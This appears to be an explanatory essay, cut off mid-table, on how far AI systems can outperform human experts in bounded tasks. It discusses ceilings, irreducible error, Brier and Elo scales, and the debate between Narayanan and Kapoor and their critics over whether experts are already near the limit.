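# How far AI can outperform human experts in bounded domains

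## What it means to outperform experts in a bounded domain

A bounded domain is a set of tasks in which the rules, the answers or the available information are fixed. Examples include board games, exams with an answer key, and forecasts that everyone must make from the same data. AI systems already beat human experts at many such tasks. How much further they could pull ahead depends on the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, which ranges from zero on some tasks to large on others.

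Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in American English) leaves no room for a machine to outperform human experts. The game always ends in a draw when both sides play soundly. A careful child can learn never to lose, even to a machine, by completing a line when possible, blocking the opponent's line when necessary, and never letting the opponent threaten two lines at once.

Chess programs beat the world champion. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a program far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history, is no longer particularly difficult to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively. But a program is just another player to compare him with. Judging him objectively would require comparing him with perfect play, which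 always secures the best result obtainable against any opponent, and nobody knows how close the programs come to that.

Noughts and crosses and chess both have fixed rules, no hidden information and no dice. They differ mainly in size. Noughts and crosses has 26,830 possible games, counting rotations and reflections as the same game, and a computer can check them all in a moment. Chess has far too many to check. The *rich domain* entry in an online reference work on AI safety calls a domain rich, relative to a given intelligence, when that intelligence cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily prove that some outcome is out of reach. Chess meets the first condition for humans, although its rules fit on a page or two.

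### Fixed answers, fixed rules, fixed information

Some domains have fixed answers. In a multiple-choice exam, each question has one correct response, so nobody can score above 100%. GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, is one such exam. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) compares experts in the relevant field, who average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, with models, which scored 85–88%. The models can therefore gain at most 15 more points on that test.

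Fixed rules only loosely constrain how far AI can outperform experts. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, and they imply that a best way to play exists, but they don't show how much better it is than the way current players play. Formal mathematics is similar because the rules of proof are fixed but the number of theorems is unlimited.

When the information is fixed and the world is uncertain, performance is limited by what the information leaves out. Suppose a bank must estimate from an application form whether a borrower will repay. A better analyst can get more out of the form, but only up to a point, because repayment also depends on illnesses, divorces and layoffs that the form does not mention and that may not have happened yet.

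A domain can be closed in one of these ways and open in another. Arithmetic has fixed answers, so two competitors who make no mistakes tie on accuracy. But *relative ability*, another entry in the same reference work, points out that a computer can be billions of times better on speed. A diagnosis from a single scan uses fixed information, but a doctor who can order a second scan can add to it.

Even chess is an open domain when real people play it. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists things a player could do in an actual game that the theory of chess leaves out, such as choosing a move likely to fool this particular opponent, annoying or bribing the opponent, swapping pieces while nobody is looking, or sabotaging the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat. Tournament organisers forbid most of these, but players may choose moves to suit the opponent's psychology,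 and that alone makes the task larger than searching for the best move. For this reason, *rich domain* ranks a real-world game of noughts and crosses as richer than an idealised game of go, in which nothing exists except the board and the players.

Sometimes people impose the bound from outside. Driverless cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, but they keep to the speed limit. Manheim notes in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that the accident figures therefore cannot be used to tell whether the cars would still be safer than people at much higher speeds. A system may have only a modest advantage on the permitted task even though its underlying ability is much greater.

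### Ceiling, headroom and comparison group

The *ceiling* of a task is the best result that any agent could reach with the information and actions allowed. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human result and the ceiling. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, so optimal play there is not superhuman, as *relative ability* notes. The same entry argues that ceilings matter even where no player has reached one, because only knowledge of the absolute limit can rule out performance far above the human level. Neither a string of victories over humans nor a string of failures can rule it out.

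Headroom depends on the task and on the best humans. The *capability gap* is the measured difference in performance between an AI system and a stated *comparison group*, which may be one expert, a team, or a team with software tools. If the comparison group consists of the best humans under the same conditions, the gap cannot exceed the headroom. If it consists of average adults, the gap can be much larger for the same AI.

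Calling a system superhuman means little without saying which humans it outperforms. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists four possible meanings: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than the collective ability of humanity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, goes further and argues that definitions based on beating humans owe their apparent success to "quietly choosing a favorable reference class".

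Some recent papers choose their human baselines carefully, but their choices differ widely. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, used 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, many of them from leading laboratories and universities. Each read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same computing power, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, though they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. A system could easily beat that sample and still lose to TasteVal's researchers.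 Even the TasteVal baseline is some way below the best human result, since the best of twenty attempts would presumably beat the best of two or three.

In games, the result also depends on the opponent. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) formally defines outperformance in two-player games. One player outperforms another if its expected payoff is higher over a repeated contest in which the two swap roles, however many times they repeat it. They swap roles because a game may favour one side, as chess favours White. The definition uses expected payoff because luck can affect results, and a backgammon match needs more games than a chess match to identify the better player.

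Ismail's main example shows that a performance ceiling becomes harder to define when the players' interests are not directly opposed. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, and the total payoff grows with each turn. Whoever moves last does better by stopping, so the other player should stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so two perfectly rational players would end the game immediately and collect very little. In experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly continue and earn considerably more. A machine that played the textbook solution would do worse than the average human. This problem does not arise in chess, because one side's gain is the other's loss and a player can secure the best guaranteed result without knowing anything about the opponent.

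A test also has a ceiling, which may be lower than the ceiling of the ability it is supposed to measure. Manheim gives the example of contest mathematics and programming, where strong humans and AI systems sometimes both get perfect scores. The measured gap is then zero, even if the AI could solve problems a hundred times harder. Chess avoided this problem because programs can play each other, so the scale kept extending after humans could no longer compete.

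### Errors that a perfect reasoner still makes

On a task with fixed information, even a perfect reasoner makes mistakes because the outcome is random or information is missing. This is *irreducible error*. In classification tasks, which sort cases into categories, researchers call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) says this rate is useful to know because there is no point in looking for further improvement if the best existing system is already close to it.

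For forecasts, the arithmetic is short enough to do in full. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a true probability p and the forecaster gives it probability f. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen, and the score is f². The expected score is therefore

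p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero when f equals p. The term p(1 − p) does not contain f, so no forecaster can change it.

If the true probability p is 0.8 and the forecast f is 0.7, the expected score is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, of which 0.16 is irreducible. A rival who knew the true probability would score about 6% better.

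The forecaster looks less unbeatable when compared with an ignorant one, who says 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. The most that anyone could improve on this is 0.09, and the forecaster who says 0.7 improves on it by 0.08, or 89% of the possible improvement. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls this ratio completeness, defined as the reduction in error that a model achieves divided by the reduction that is achievable. It is more informative than the raw score, because a raw score of 0.17 could come from excellent forecasts of nearly random events or from poor forecasts of predictable ones.

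"Irreducible" means irreducible given certain information. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a general version of the formula above and illustrates the point with two equally common groups of cases. The event has a probability of 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. A forecaster who cannot tell the groups apart should say 0.5 every time. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time overall, and they score 0.25. A forecaster who can tell the groups apart says 0.9 or 0.1 and scores 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes entirely from knowing the group, and greater intelligence could not close the gap without that information. So if an AI system forecasts better than experts but had different data, its advantage may have nothing to do with reasoning.

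Luck can also temporarily raise a score above the limit. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) tests prediction methods on cases whose exact probabilities are known, and it separates expected accuracy, which cannot exceed the limit, from accuracy on one set of actual outcomes, which can. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the best strategy is to call heads every time, which has an expected accuracy of 80%. Over ten tosses, that strategy gets nine or ten right more than a third of the time, so a short test can make an ordinary forecaster look better than a perfect one.

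### How the scale changes the gap

Chess has no answer key, so players' strength has to come from their results against each other. The usual measure is the Elo rating, on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. For a player rated a against a player rated b, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 400 points, the formula gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), which is 10/11 or about 0.91. A player can reach that score without winning 91% of the games, for example with 82 wins and 18 draws out of 100. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (2026) expresses the same relation as odds, with 400 points corresponding to ten to one and every further 400 multiplying the odds by ten. At larger leads the expected score barely rises, from 0.990 at 800 points to 0.999 at 1,200.

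The formula is an approximation. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives 0.92 for rating differences of 392 to 411 points because it uses a slightly different curve. In practice, favourites may score slightly less than either figure. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that higher-rated players scored 88.2% in 836 games with a difference of exactly 400 points, which the formula would predict for a lead of about 350.

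Elo ratings have no natural zero, and FIDE's regulations describe the scale as arbitrary. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), an economic study of classical chess, explains that adding the same number to everyone's rating changes no predictions, and neither does stretching the scale along with the curve that converts rating differences into expected scores. It therefore makes no sense to call a program rated 3,600 "a quarter stronger" than a player rated 2,880. The scale also has no mark for perfect play. A child and a supercomputer that always draw at noughts and crosses will end up with the same rating.

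Percentages look more solid, but they leave a choice too. Suppose experts answer 90% of the questions in some field correctly and an AI answers 99%. The AI is 9 points ahead. It also makes one tenth of the errors, 1 in 100 against 10 in 100. And its odds of a correct answer are 99 to 1 where the experts' are 9 to 1, so they are 11 times as high. On the Elo curve, a factor of 11 in the odds would be worth about 417 points. An equal gain of 9 points in the middle of the range looks quite different:

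| Measure | From 50% to 59% | From 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 9 | 9 |
| Errors left, as a share of the original errors | 82% | 10% |
| Factor by which the odds of a correct answer rise | 1.4 | 11 |

All of these figures are correct, and people who disagree about whether AI is "slightly" or "vastly" better than experts may be reading different rows. Points are a natural measure when every correct answer is worth the same, and the error count is more useful when mistakes lead to financial losses or deaths.

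Romero and colleagues propose a logarithmic scale anchored to the human population. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, a question that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2, and so on. This makes different tests comparable, but the levels are somewhat uncertain because nobody has tested the whole world and the researchers use language models to extrapolate from the groups that have taken the tests.

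How much higher the AI can score also depends on the accuracy of the answer key. If the key is flawless, the experts' 90% is 10 points below the maximum, and the AI has covered nine of those points. It could still go from 99% to 99.9%, which would raise its odds of a correct answer about tenfold again. If the key is wrong on one question in a hundred, a system that always gives the true answer scores 99%, so the AI may already be at the maximum.

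## The case that experts are already near the limit in most fields

Several writers argue that good experts are already close to the best possible result in most professional work, and that AI will therefore never outperform them by much. Most of that work has no visible maximum, however, so it is harder to tell how much room for improvement remains than it is with a score of 99% on an exam.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, explains why they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They think there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which human weaknesses matter so much that AI can far outperform people, as it did in chess. In many other areas, they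 expect randomness in the events themselves to cause a high irreducible error, and they believe that people are "essentially near that limit".

Chess is different, in their account, because it rewards speed. A chess program examines so many positions that a human partner can hardly improve on the moves it recommends. Most work doesn't require long calculations at high speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the rest.

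Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that chess also differs from many other tasks because players can see everything relevant on the board and the rules are simple. Better algorithms and more computing power therefore keep producing stronger chess programs. Translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge, which a faster processor doesn't supply.

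Even in chess, machines lead humans by much less than they do in arithmetic. Am I Stronger Yet?'s *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* contrasts the game with multiplication, at which computers vastly outperform people, and suggests that the difference arises because chess depends partly on strategic patterns, which some human brains process rather well. If so, the size of a machine's lead depends on how badly a task suits the brain, and machines should have smaller leads in tasks that suit it better than chess does.

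### Three kinds of limit

In a talk at the World Bank's ABCDE conference in July 2025, Narayanan sorted the limits on human performance into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and knowledge limits (as in medical research). His slide on the subject ended with the thesis that "most tasks aren't like chess".

AI can have a very large advantage where human performance is limited by computation. People play chess badly because they cannot calculate enough, so a machine that calculates more will beat them, and it can keep improving with better hardware until it plays perfectly.

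If a task has an intrinsic limit and people are already close to it, AI has little room to outperform them. Narayanan thinks writing can only get so persuasive. On a 2025 Electronic Frontier Foundation podcast, he said that no magic text will persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. He also said that people aren't better writers partly because nobody is sure what being a better writer would mean. This argument is weaker, because if readers can't agree on which of two essays is better, no test will show that an AI writes better than people, but that doesn't mean either essay is as good as an essay can be.

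Narayanan argued on the podcast that doctors are limited by how much medical research has established about the body and about drugs, not by slow thinking. At the World Bank he added that a superhuman medical researcher would have to experiment on thousands of people without supervision, and that society will never allow this. On this view, an AI doctor and a human doctor work from the same findings, so the gap between them stays small, and each new trial raises the limit for both. This assumes that human doctors already make good use of existing research, but no single doctor has read more than a small fraction of it.

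Narayanan concluded from the intrinsic and knowledge limits, on the podcast, that in the vast majority of tasks AI will not become better than human professionals, "or at least much better". With that qualification, his claim is consistent with a system that makes 10% fewer mistakes than a good radiologist.

### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor make the claim testable with two predictions. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

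The condition about self-interest excludes much of what researchers usually measure. In some tests that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, people talked to an AI and then reported whether they believed a claim, which required no sacrifice. In others the sacrifice was small, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity unprompted. An AI that beat skilled humans at either task would not disprove the prediction.

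"Meaningfully" is harder to define. The two authors put no number on it, and they admit that it isn't clear how much slack to allow for minor human weaknesses. One such weakness is poor calibration, where a forecaster's probabilities don't match how often the events happen. Suppose a team forecasts events that each have a true probability of 0.7, and it habitually says 0.85. Its expected Brier score is an irreducible 0.21 plus (0.85 − 0.7)² = 0.0225, or 0.2325 in total. An AI that always said 0.7 would have an expected score almost 10% lower. The prediction doesn't specify whether that would be a meaningful lead or a calibration problem to be excused.

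The other example of a minor weakness, limited patience in persuasion, may not be minor. A persuader that never tires and can talk to each person for as long as that person is willing might succeed mostly because of its patience.

### Why the comparison is with teams that have tools

Narayanan and Kapoor count tools as part of human ability, so they compare AI with a team, though this may seem unfair. Their reason is that people today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools.

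The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, disputed this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that evolution on the African savanna never selected anyone for a good Brier score, so there is no reason to think humans have reached the best one possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that he had missed their point. They asked whether he thought they were suggesting that a time-travelling savanna-dweller could predict elections.

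Much of the gap between AI and human experts can disappear when the AI is compared with a team's average forecast instead of with individual forecasters. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and five forecasters say 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their expected Brier scores average 0.23, of which 0.21 is irreducible and 0.02 comes from their own errors. The average of their forecasts is 0.7, which has no error. An AI that knew the true probability would therefore beat the individual forecasters by an average of 0.02 but only tie with the team. Averaging helps real forecasters less than this because they read the same newspapers and share many of their mistakes. A simple program could correct some of these shared mistakes, for instance by making the forecasts of a consistently overconfident team less extreme.

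Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures capture nearly all of the possible gain in forecasting. They reason that the calculations in a forecast are relatively straightforward, so a huge amount of extra computing adds little, whereas training and better data can add a great deal. They also argue that the limit can change, because better polls make elections easier to predict and research with AI may teach human forecasters to do better.

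The result depends heavily on which tools the team may use. The predictions mention simple automated tools, but in the original essay Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI can usefully be called smarter than people who have AI to help them, and their September 2025 reply counts AI among the tools that people master. A team that can consult the system it competes against can tie by copying that system's answers, and would fall behind only if it overruled the system when the system was right. That comparison is reasonable for finding out whether people can stay in charge, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mostly care about. But it is close to useless for measuring how far AI can outperform experts, so a test of that should limit the team to simple tools.

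### Intelligence as a ratio, and reasoning as filling gaps

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, objects to treating intelligence like height, as a quantity that could grow without end. In posts from March 2026, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more polishing hardly changes it.

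An engine cannot deliver more energy than its fuel contains. An engine that converts 90% of that energy into motion can improve by at most a ninth, while one that converts 10% could in principle improve tenfold. We can therefore conclude little from the existence of a limit until someone measures how close people are to it. Chollet evidently thinks smart individuals are near the optimum, though he grants they aren't quite there, but the passage Smith quotes contains no measurement.

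A ratio also limits only what a mind can get from a given amount of material. If two students learn equally well from each book, the one who reads a thousand times as many will still know far more. Chollet accepts that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but answers that people can mostly get these through external tools. His argument therefore relies on people's use of tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor's does.

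Smith isn't convinced that tools can do this. People in a team must each understand a piece of the problem and explain it to the others, whereas a machine can work on a vast pattern without breaking it up. For example, researchers spent decades looking for simple laws behind language and made little progress, and then language models learned to write like people without anyone finding those laws. Smith suggests that economics, politics or turbulent air might have similar regularities, which a machine could learn even though they are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. If they do, groups of people with older tools are a long way from the limit in those fields. Nobody yet knows how many fields are like that.

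He has some sympathy for the other side, and a year earlier had proposed that humans might be close to the theoretical maximum in a few specialities, such as drawing patterns from sparse data. He wrote that Terence Tao would seem superhuman when talking about mathematics, but like a fairly smart ordinary man when talking about where to get lunch. AI may well never be much better than thoughtful people at recommending lunch, but this example has the same weakness as the example of writing, because nobody has a way to score the recommendations.

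Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, argues that people hold "a thin scatter of facts about the world" and use reasoning to fill in the rest. Where the known facts are a good guide to what lies between them and answers are easy to check, a strong reasoner is "close to godlike". Sosin puts coding, mathematics and most administrative work in this group. But he thinks most of what matters emerges from complex systems, where the known facts are a poor guide. There, even a better reasoner has to wait for new observations, because reasoning "doesn't produce new facts".

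Smith attributes the difficulty to chaos, in which tiny measurement errors grow until a prediction is worthless. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely then extends the useful forecast by about 3.3 days, since 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. The next 3.3 days require another tenfold improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would need the same improvements in measurement, so this is a solid argument for diminishing returns in chaotic systems.

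Sosin's argument concerns what nobody could infer from the known facts. It doesn't establish how much of what could be inferred people have already worked out. His exceptions of coding, mathematics and most administrative work also make up a good share of office work. That seems inconsistent with the claim that only a few real tasks resemble chess.

### Why a ceiling does not show that experts are near it

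Irreducible error proves that a limit exists, but showing that experts are near that limit takes separate evidence. The forecaster who scored 0.17, when the irreducible error was 0.16, had achieved 89% of the possible improvement over guessing. Experts in an equally random field might score 0.24, which would be only 11% of the possible improvement.

Randomness can be a reason to expect experts to fall well short of the limit, because people learn slowly when good decisions often turn out badly and bad ones often turn out well. A chess player who blunders usually loses the piece within a few moves and learns from it. A recruiter who turns down an excellent applicant never finds out, and one who hires a poor applicant may blame bad luck, which is sometimes the real cause. A field with a high irreducible error may therefore have plenty of room to improve on experts, although less than its raw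 error rate suggests.

Narayanan's favourite comparison has the same gap. In his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *What will be left for us to work on?*, he observed that chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, and said that a surprising number of tasks have similar inherent limits that "we are pretty much already at". But a limit on forecasts a year ahead doesn't show how much better forecasts a week ahead could become. Today's forecasts also depend on satellites and supercomputers, so even if they are near the limit, an expert with only a barometer and a view of the sky would be far from it.

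Better evidence comes from cases where elaborate methods fail to beat simple ones. For their book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed the evidence on programs that courts use to predict who will commit a crime, and found the programs not very accurate. On the EFF podcast, Narayanan said one legitimate way to see these programs is that they predict only that people with more past arrests are more likely to be arrested again. He explained that many crimes happen on the spur of the moment or depend on chance events still to come. If a sophisticated method can't improve on counting arrests, the records probably contain little else that would help, which suggests a low limit on how accurate predictions from them can be. This doesn't show how close judges are to that limit, which would require scoring the judges' own predictions on the same defendants.

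Narayanan and Kapoor describe the idea that humans are close to the limit in geopolitical forecasting as a hypothesis, and that description seems right. Their argument that forecasting needs little calculation is a reason to doubt that AI will outperform people through speed, but it doesn't rule out other advantages, such as reading far more of the relevant material than any team could.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said in 2026

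As of July 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had not revised the claim, though they still allowed for a great deal of automation. In a 2025 World Bank talk, Narayanan accepted that most of today's cognitive tasks might one day be automatable. At Stanford in May 2026, he called the possibility that AI will automate most cognitive labour "worth taking seriously" and said the real bottlenecks were downstream of what AI can do. The same month, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues wrote of mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan went further and said that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. People would keep the work that has no precise specification, including deciding what to do next.

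These statements are compatible with the original thesis. An AI could take over all of a translator's work and still translate no better than a good translator, because its lower cost and greater speed are reason enough to use it.

In his ICML keynote, Narayanan repeated the thesis and added that where people still fall short of the limit, the cause in the vast majority of tasks is their learning and tools, not their biology. He described a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act alone, which he thought people could win. He said AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can verify, so he expected it to keep improving at technical skills. He thought AI still lagged well behind people in creativity, though he allowed that there might be a few counterexamples in narrow domains, such as the Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions left by the mathematician Paul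 Erdős.

Mathematics now looks like a bigger exception than that. Smith reports that solving Erdős problems has become "almost child's play" for the best models and that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The keynote also came before AI's larger mathematical results of autumn 2026. These results don't bear directly on the two predictions, because a proof doesn't depend on chance or missing data, and so mathematics has no irreducible error of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor expect in elections.

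AI's results in mathematics cast doubt on the claim that relatively few tasks resemble chess. AI has solved mathematical problems that the field's best practitioners had failed to solve for decades. Mathematics is a profession, so these results are harder to dismiss than those in chess and similar games, which were for years the standard examples of machines far surpassing experts. If what matters is whether someone can check the result, the number of tasks that resemble chess grows whenever people find a way to check work they previously had to judge by eye.

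## The case that human ability marks no limit

The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible in some fields, but sees no reason why the limit on performance should be the level of today's best humans. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor draws on the history of human records and on evolution. Other writers reach a similar conclusion by examining how experts think or what computers can do that brains cannot.

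### The best human keeps being overtaken

The AI Futures Project argues that more extreme talents appear as populations grow, and that better tools and methods raise the top level further. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will probably lose to the best in the world. People regard each genius as the limit of human potential until the next one does better.

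The essay applies this to forecasting. Someone looking for the upper limit in 1980 would have picked professional pundits. By 2010 the obvious choice would have been individual superforecasters, people whose forecasts of world events are reliably far more accurate than most people's, and by 2020 it would have been teams of them. Narayanan and Kapoor now choose teams with simple automated tools. The essay compares choosing a limit this way to noticing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that 25 miles per hour must be the speed of light.

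Larger populations tend to have better champions, which is a good reason not to treat any record as final. But records also keep falling when there is almost no room for improvement. If skill at a task is spread evenly between 0 and a ceiling of 1, the best of n people will fall short of the ceiling by 1/(n + 1) on average. That is about a hundredth in a village of a hundred people and a millionth in a city of a million. The city's champion is likely to beat the village's, but the ceiling leaves almost no room for anyone to beat the city's champion.

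The AI Futures Project thinks talent has a long tail, with the best performers not bunched together at the top. Even then, the ability of the best person rises more and more slowly as the population grows, unless the tail is very heavy. On a normal curve, the best person in 100 is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, the best in a million about 4.8, and the best in 8 billion about 6.3. Going from a city of a million to the whole world multiplies the population by 8,000 but adds only 1.5 standard deviations.

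The size of successive improvements is therefore more informative than the fact that they keep coming. A reader commenting on the essay illustrates this with the record for the mile. If one generation of runners cuts the record by four seconds, the next by two, and each later generation by half as much as the one before, it will keep falling forever but never by more than eight seconds in total.

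The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room for improvement "may not be very much". In a footnote, it allows that the limit could be "anywhere (including exactly where we are now)". It expects only that most cognitive skills have a maximum above the current human level. This claim is much weaker than the comparison with the speed of light suggests, and much easier to defend.

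### What evolution did not select for

The essay argues that our ancestors gained no evolutionary advantage from making accurate probability forecasts, and the same reasoning applies to most modern work. Steve Newman gives an example in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*. The processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime. Each multiplication takes only a few million very simple steps, but human brains evolved for other things and perform those steps extremely inefficiently.

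Newman adds that even when evolution favours a trait, the trait is limited by what flesh can do. A cheetah, for example, is slower than a racing car. He considers it a coherent hypothesis that people are near the limit of how cleverly anyone could run a research programme, but he sees no evidence for it. He also grants that machines may never do much better than people in some areas.

The evolutionary argument overlooks tasks that are easy enough for humans to do perfectly. Evolution never selected anyone for noughts and crosses, yet a careful child plays it perfectly, because everyone above a certain level of ability gets the same best result. It would be a strange coincidence if the human brain were the most capable mind that physics allows, but humans don't need such a mind to reach the limit on an easy task.

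How far a machine can outperform an expert depends on the task, as a made-up scale of ability shows. Suppose an expert has 5 units of ability and a machine has 50. In one task, each unit halves the avoidable error (the error above the irreducible part). The expert has about 3% of it left, so the machine can improve on the expert by at most that 3%. In a second task, each unit removes only 1% of the remaining avoidable error, so the expert still has 95% of the original amount and the machine has 61%. The evolutionary argument gives good grounds for expecting machines to have more units than experts, but it doesn't show which kind of task forecasting or medicine is.

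### What human expertise consists of

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala reviews the psychology of expertise to find out which parts of it a machine could improve. Sotala identifies a large store of patterns and the ability to run mental simulations with them.

The patterns let an expert recognise a situation and know at once what to do. An experienced firefighter who sees a typical garage fire knows which signs to watch, what should happen next and how crews normally respond. A novice has to reason through the options, and often does badly because he can't tell which facts matter. When the situation is unfamiliar, the expert imagines how different actions would turn out. A firefighter planning a difficult rescue might imagine attaching the harness in different places and reject those that would injure the victim.

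People acquire these patterns only if they get feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, while court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers perform badly. In some fields, experienced practitioners are hardly better than beginners. A machine that learned from the same poor feedback would have the same problem, though it could learn from far more cases.

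According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. One professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict how Poland's economy would develop after socialism, and did fairly well. His main mistake was to overestimate how fast unemployment would rise. It rose more slowly because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive factories than it had promised. Sotala suggests that adding the government's caution to the model might have made it considerably more accurate.

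He thinks a machine could lift several of the constraints on human experts:

- It could hold many more factors in working memory, as computer models with thousands of variables already do.
- It could research several parts of a question at once and share the findings between them, where a person must put one part aside to work on another.
- It could study all its experience as closely as a chess student studies a grandmaster's game, which people find too tiring to do for long.
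- It would escape the physical limits on brains, such as the width of the birth canal, the energy that neurons use and the slowness of nerve signals.

Sotala warns that a simulated brain's working memory could not be enlarged simply by installing more memory, as in a computer, because human working memory may depend on how well someone separates relevant from irrelevant information.

Sotala also offers evidence that better thinking would improve predictions. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants in the same tournament predicted events 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors. Sotala infers that a small improvement in a simulation can make it much more accurate. But the result is also consistent with a handful of factors containing most of what anyone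 can know about such events, in which case considering thousands more would add little.

His other evidence comes from a long-running American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. About 1% of the general population hold a patent. Among people in the top 1% of ability, the figure was 3.8% for the lowest quarter and 7.5% for the highest, and it reached 19% in a group selected for ability found in one in 10,000 people. Greater ability evidently continues to help even at the top of the human range. However, invention is open-ended, and the same people might have performed equally well at a task with a low ceiling.

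Sotala concedes that noise and complexity limit prediction. He notes that small measurement errors grow, and that longer forecasts can become exponentially harder to compute because the number of possible futures multiplies with each step ahead. He quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

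Sotala answers that the existence of such limits doesn't mean humans are near them, and that predictability depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory and learned from it what to measure. He adds that an AI wouldn't need to foresee everything, because it could react to events as they happened, as a good player does in a game. He concludes that the limits of prediction do little in practice to limit AI's capabilities. That may be right for an AI that can act and adjust, but it doesn't follow for a forecaster who must give one probability and wait, since fast reactions can't improve a forecast already made.

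### Advantages that grow with computing power

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together. They define superintelligence as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They fix the date so that the experts can't win by building a superintelligence first.

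Their main reason is that digital systems have six advantages over brains, all of which increase with computing power. Faster computers help people too, but they help AI systems more. The advantages differ in what they could do for the quality of a single answer:

| Advantage of digital systems | Could it improve one answer to a fixed question? |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Yes, if there is more relevant material than an expert could read |
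| Faster internal processing | Yes, if more calculation leads to a better answer |
| Larger working memory and more memorised material | Yes, if the answer depends on many facts at once |
| Ability to move between computers | Only by giving the system better hardware |
| Exact copying, including everything learned so far | Not much, because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes |
| Rapid sharing of experience between copies | Yes, if judgement improves with the number of cases seen |

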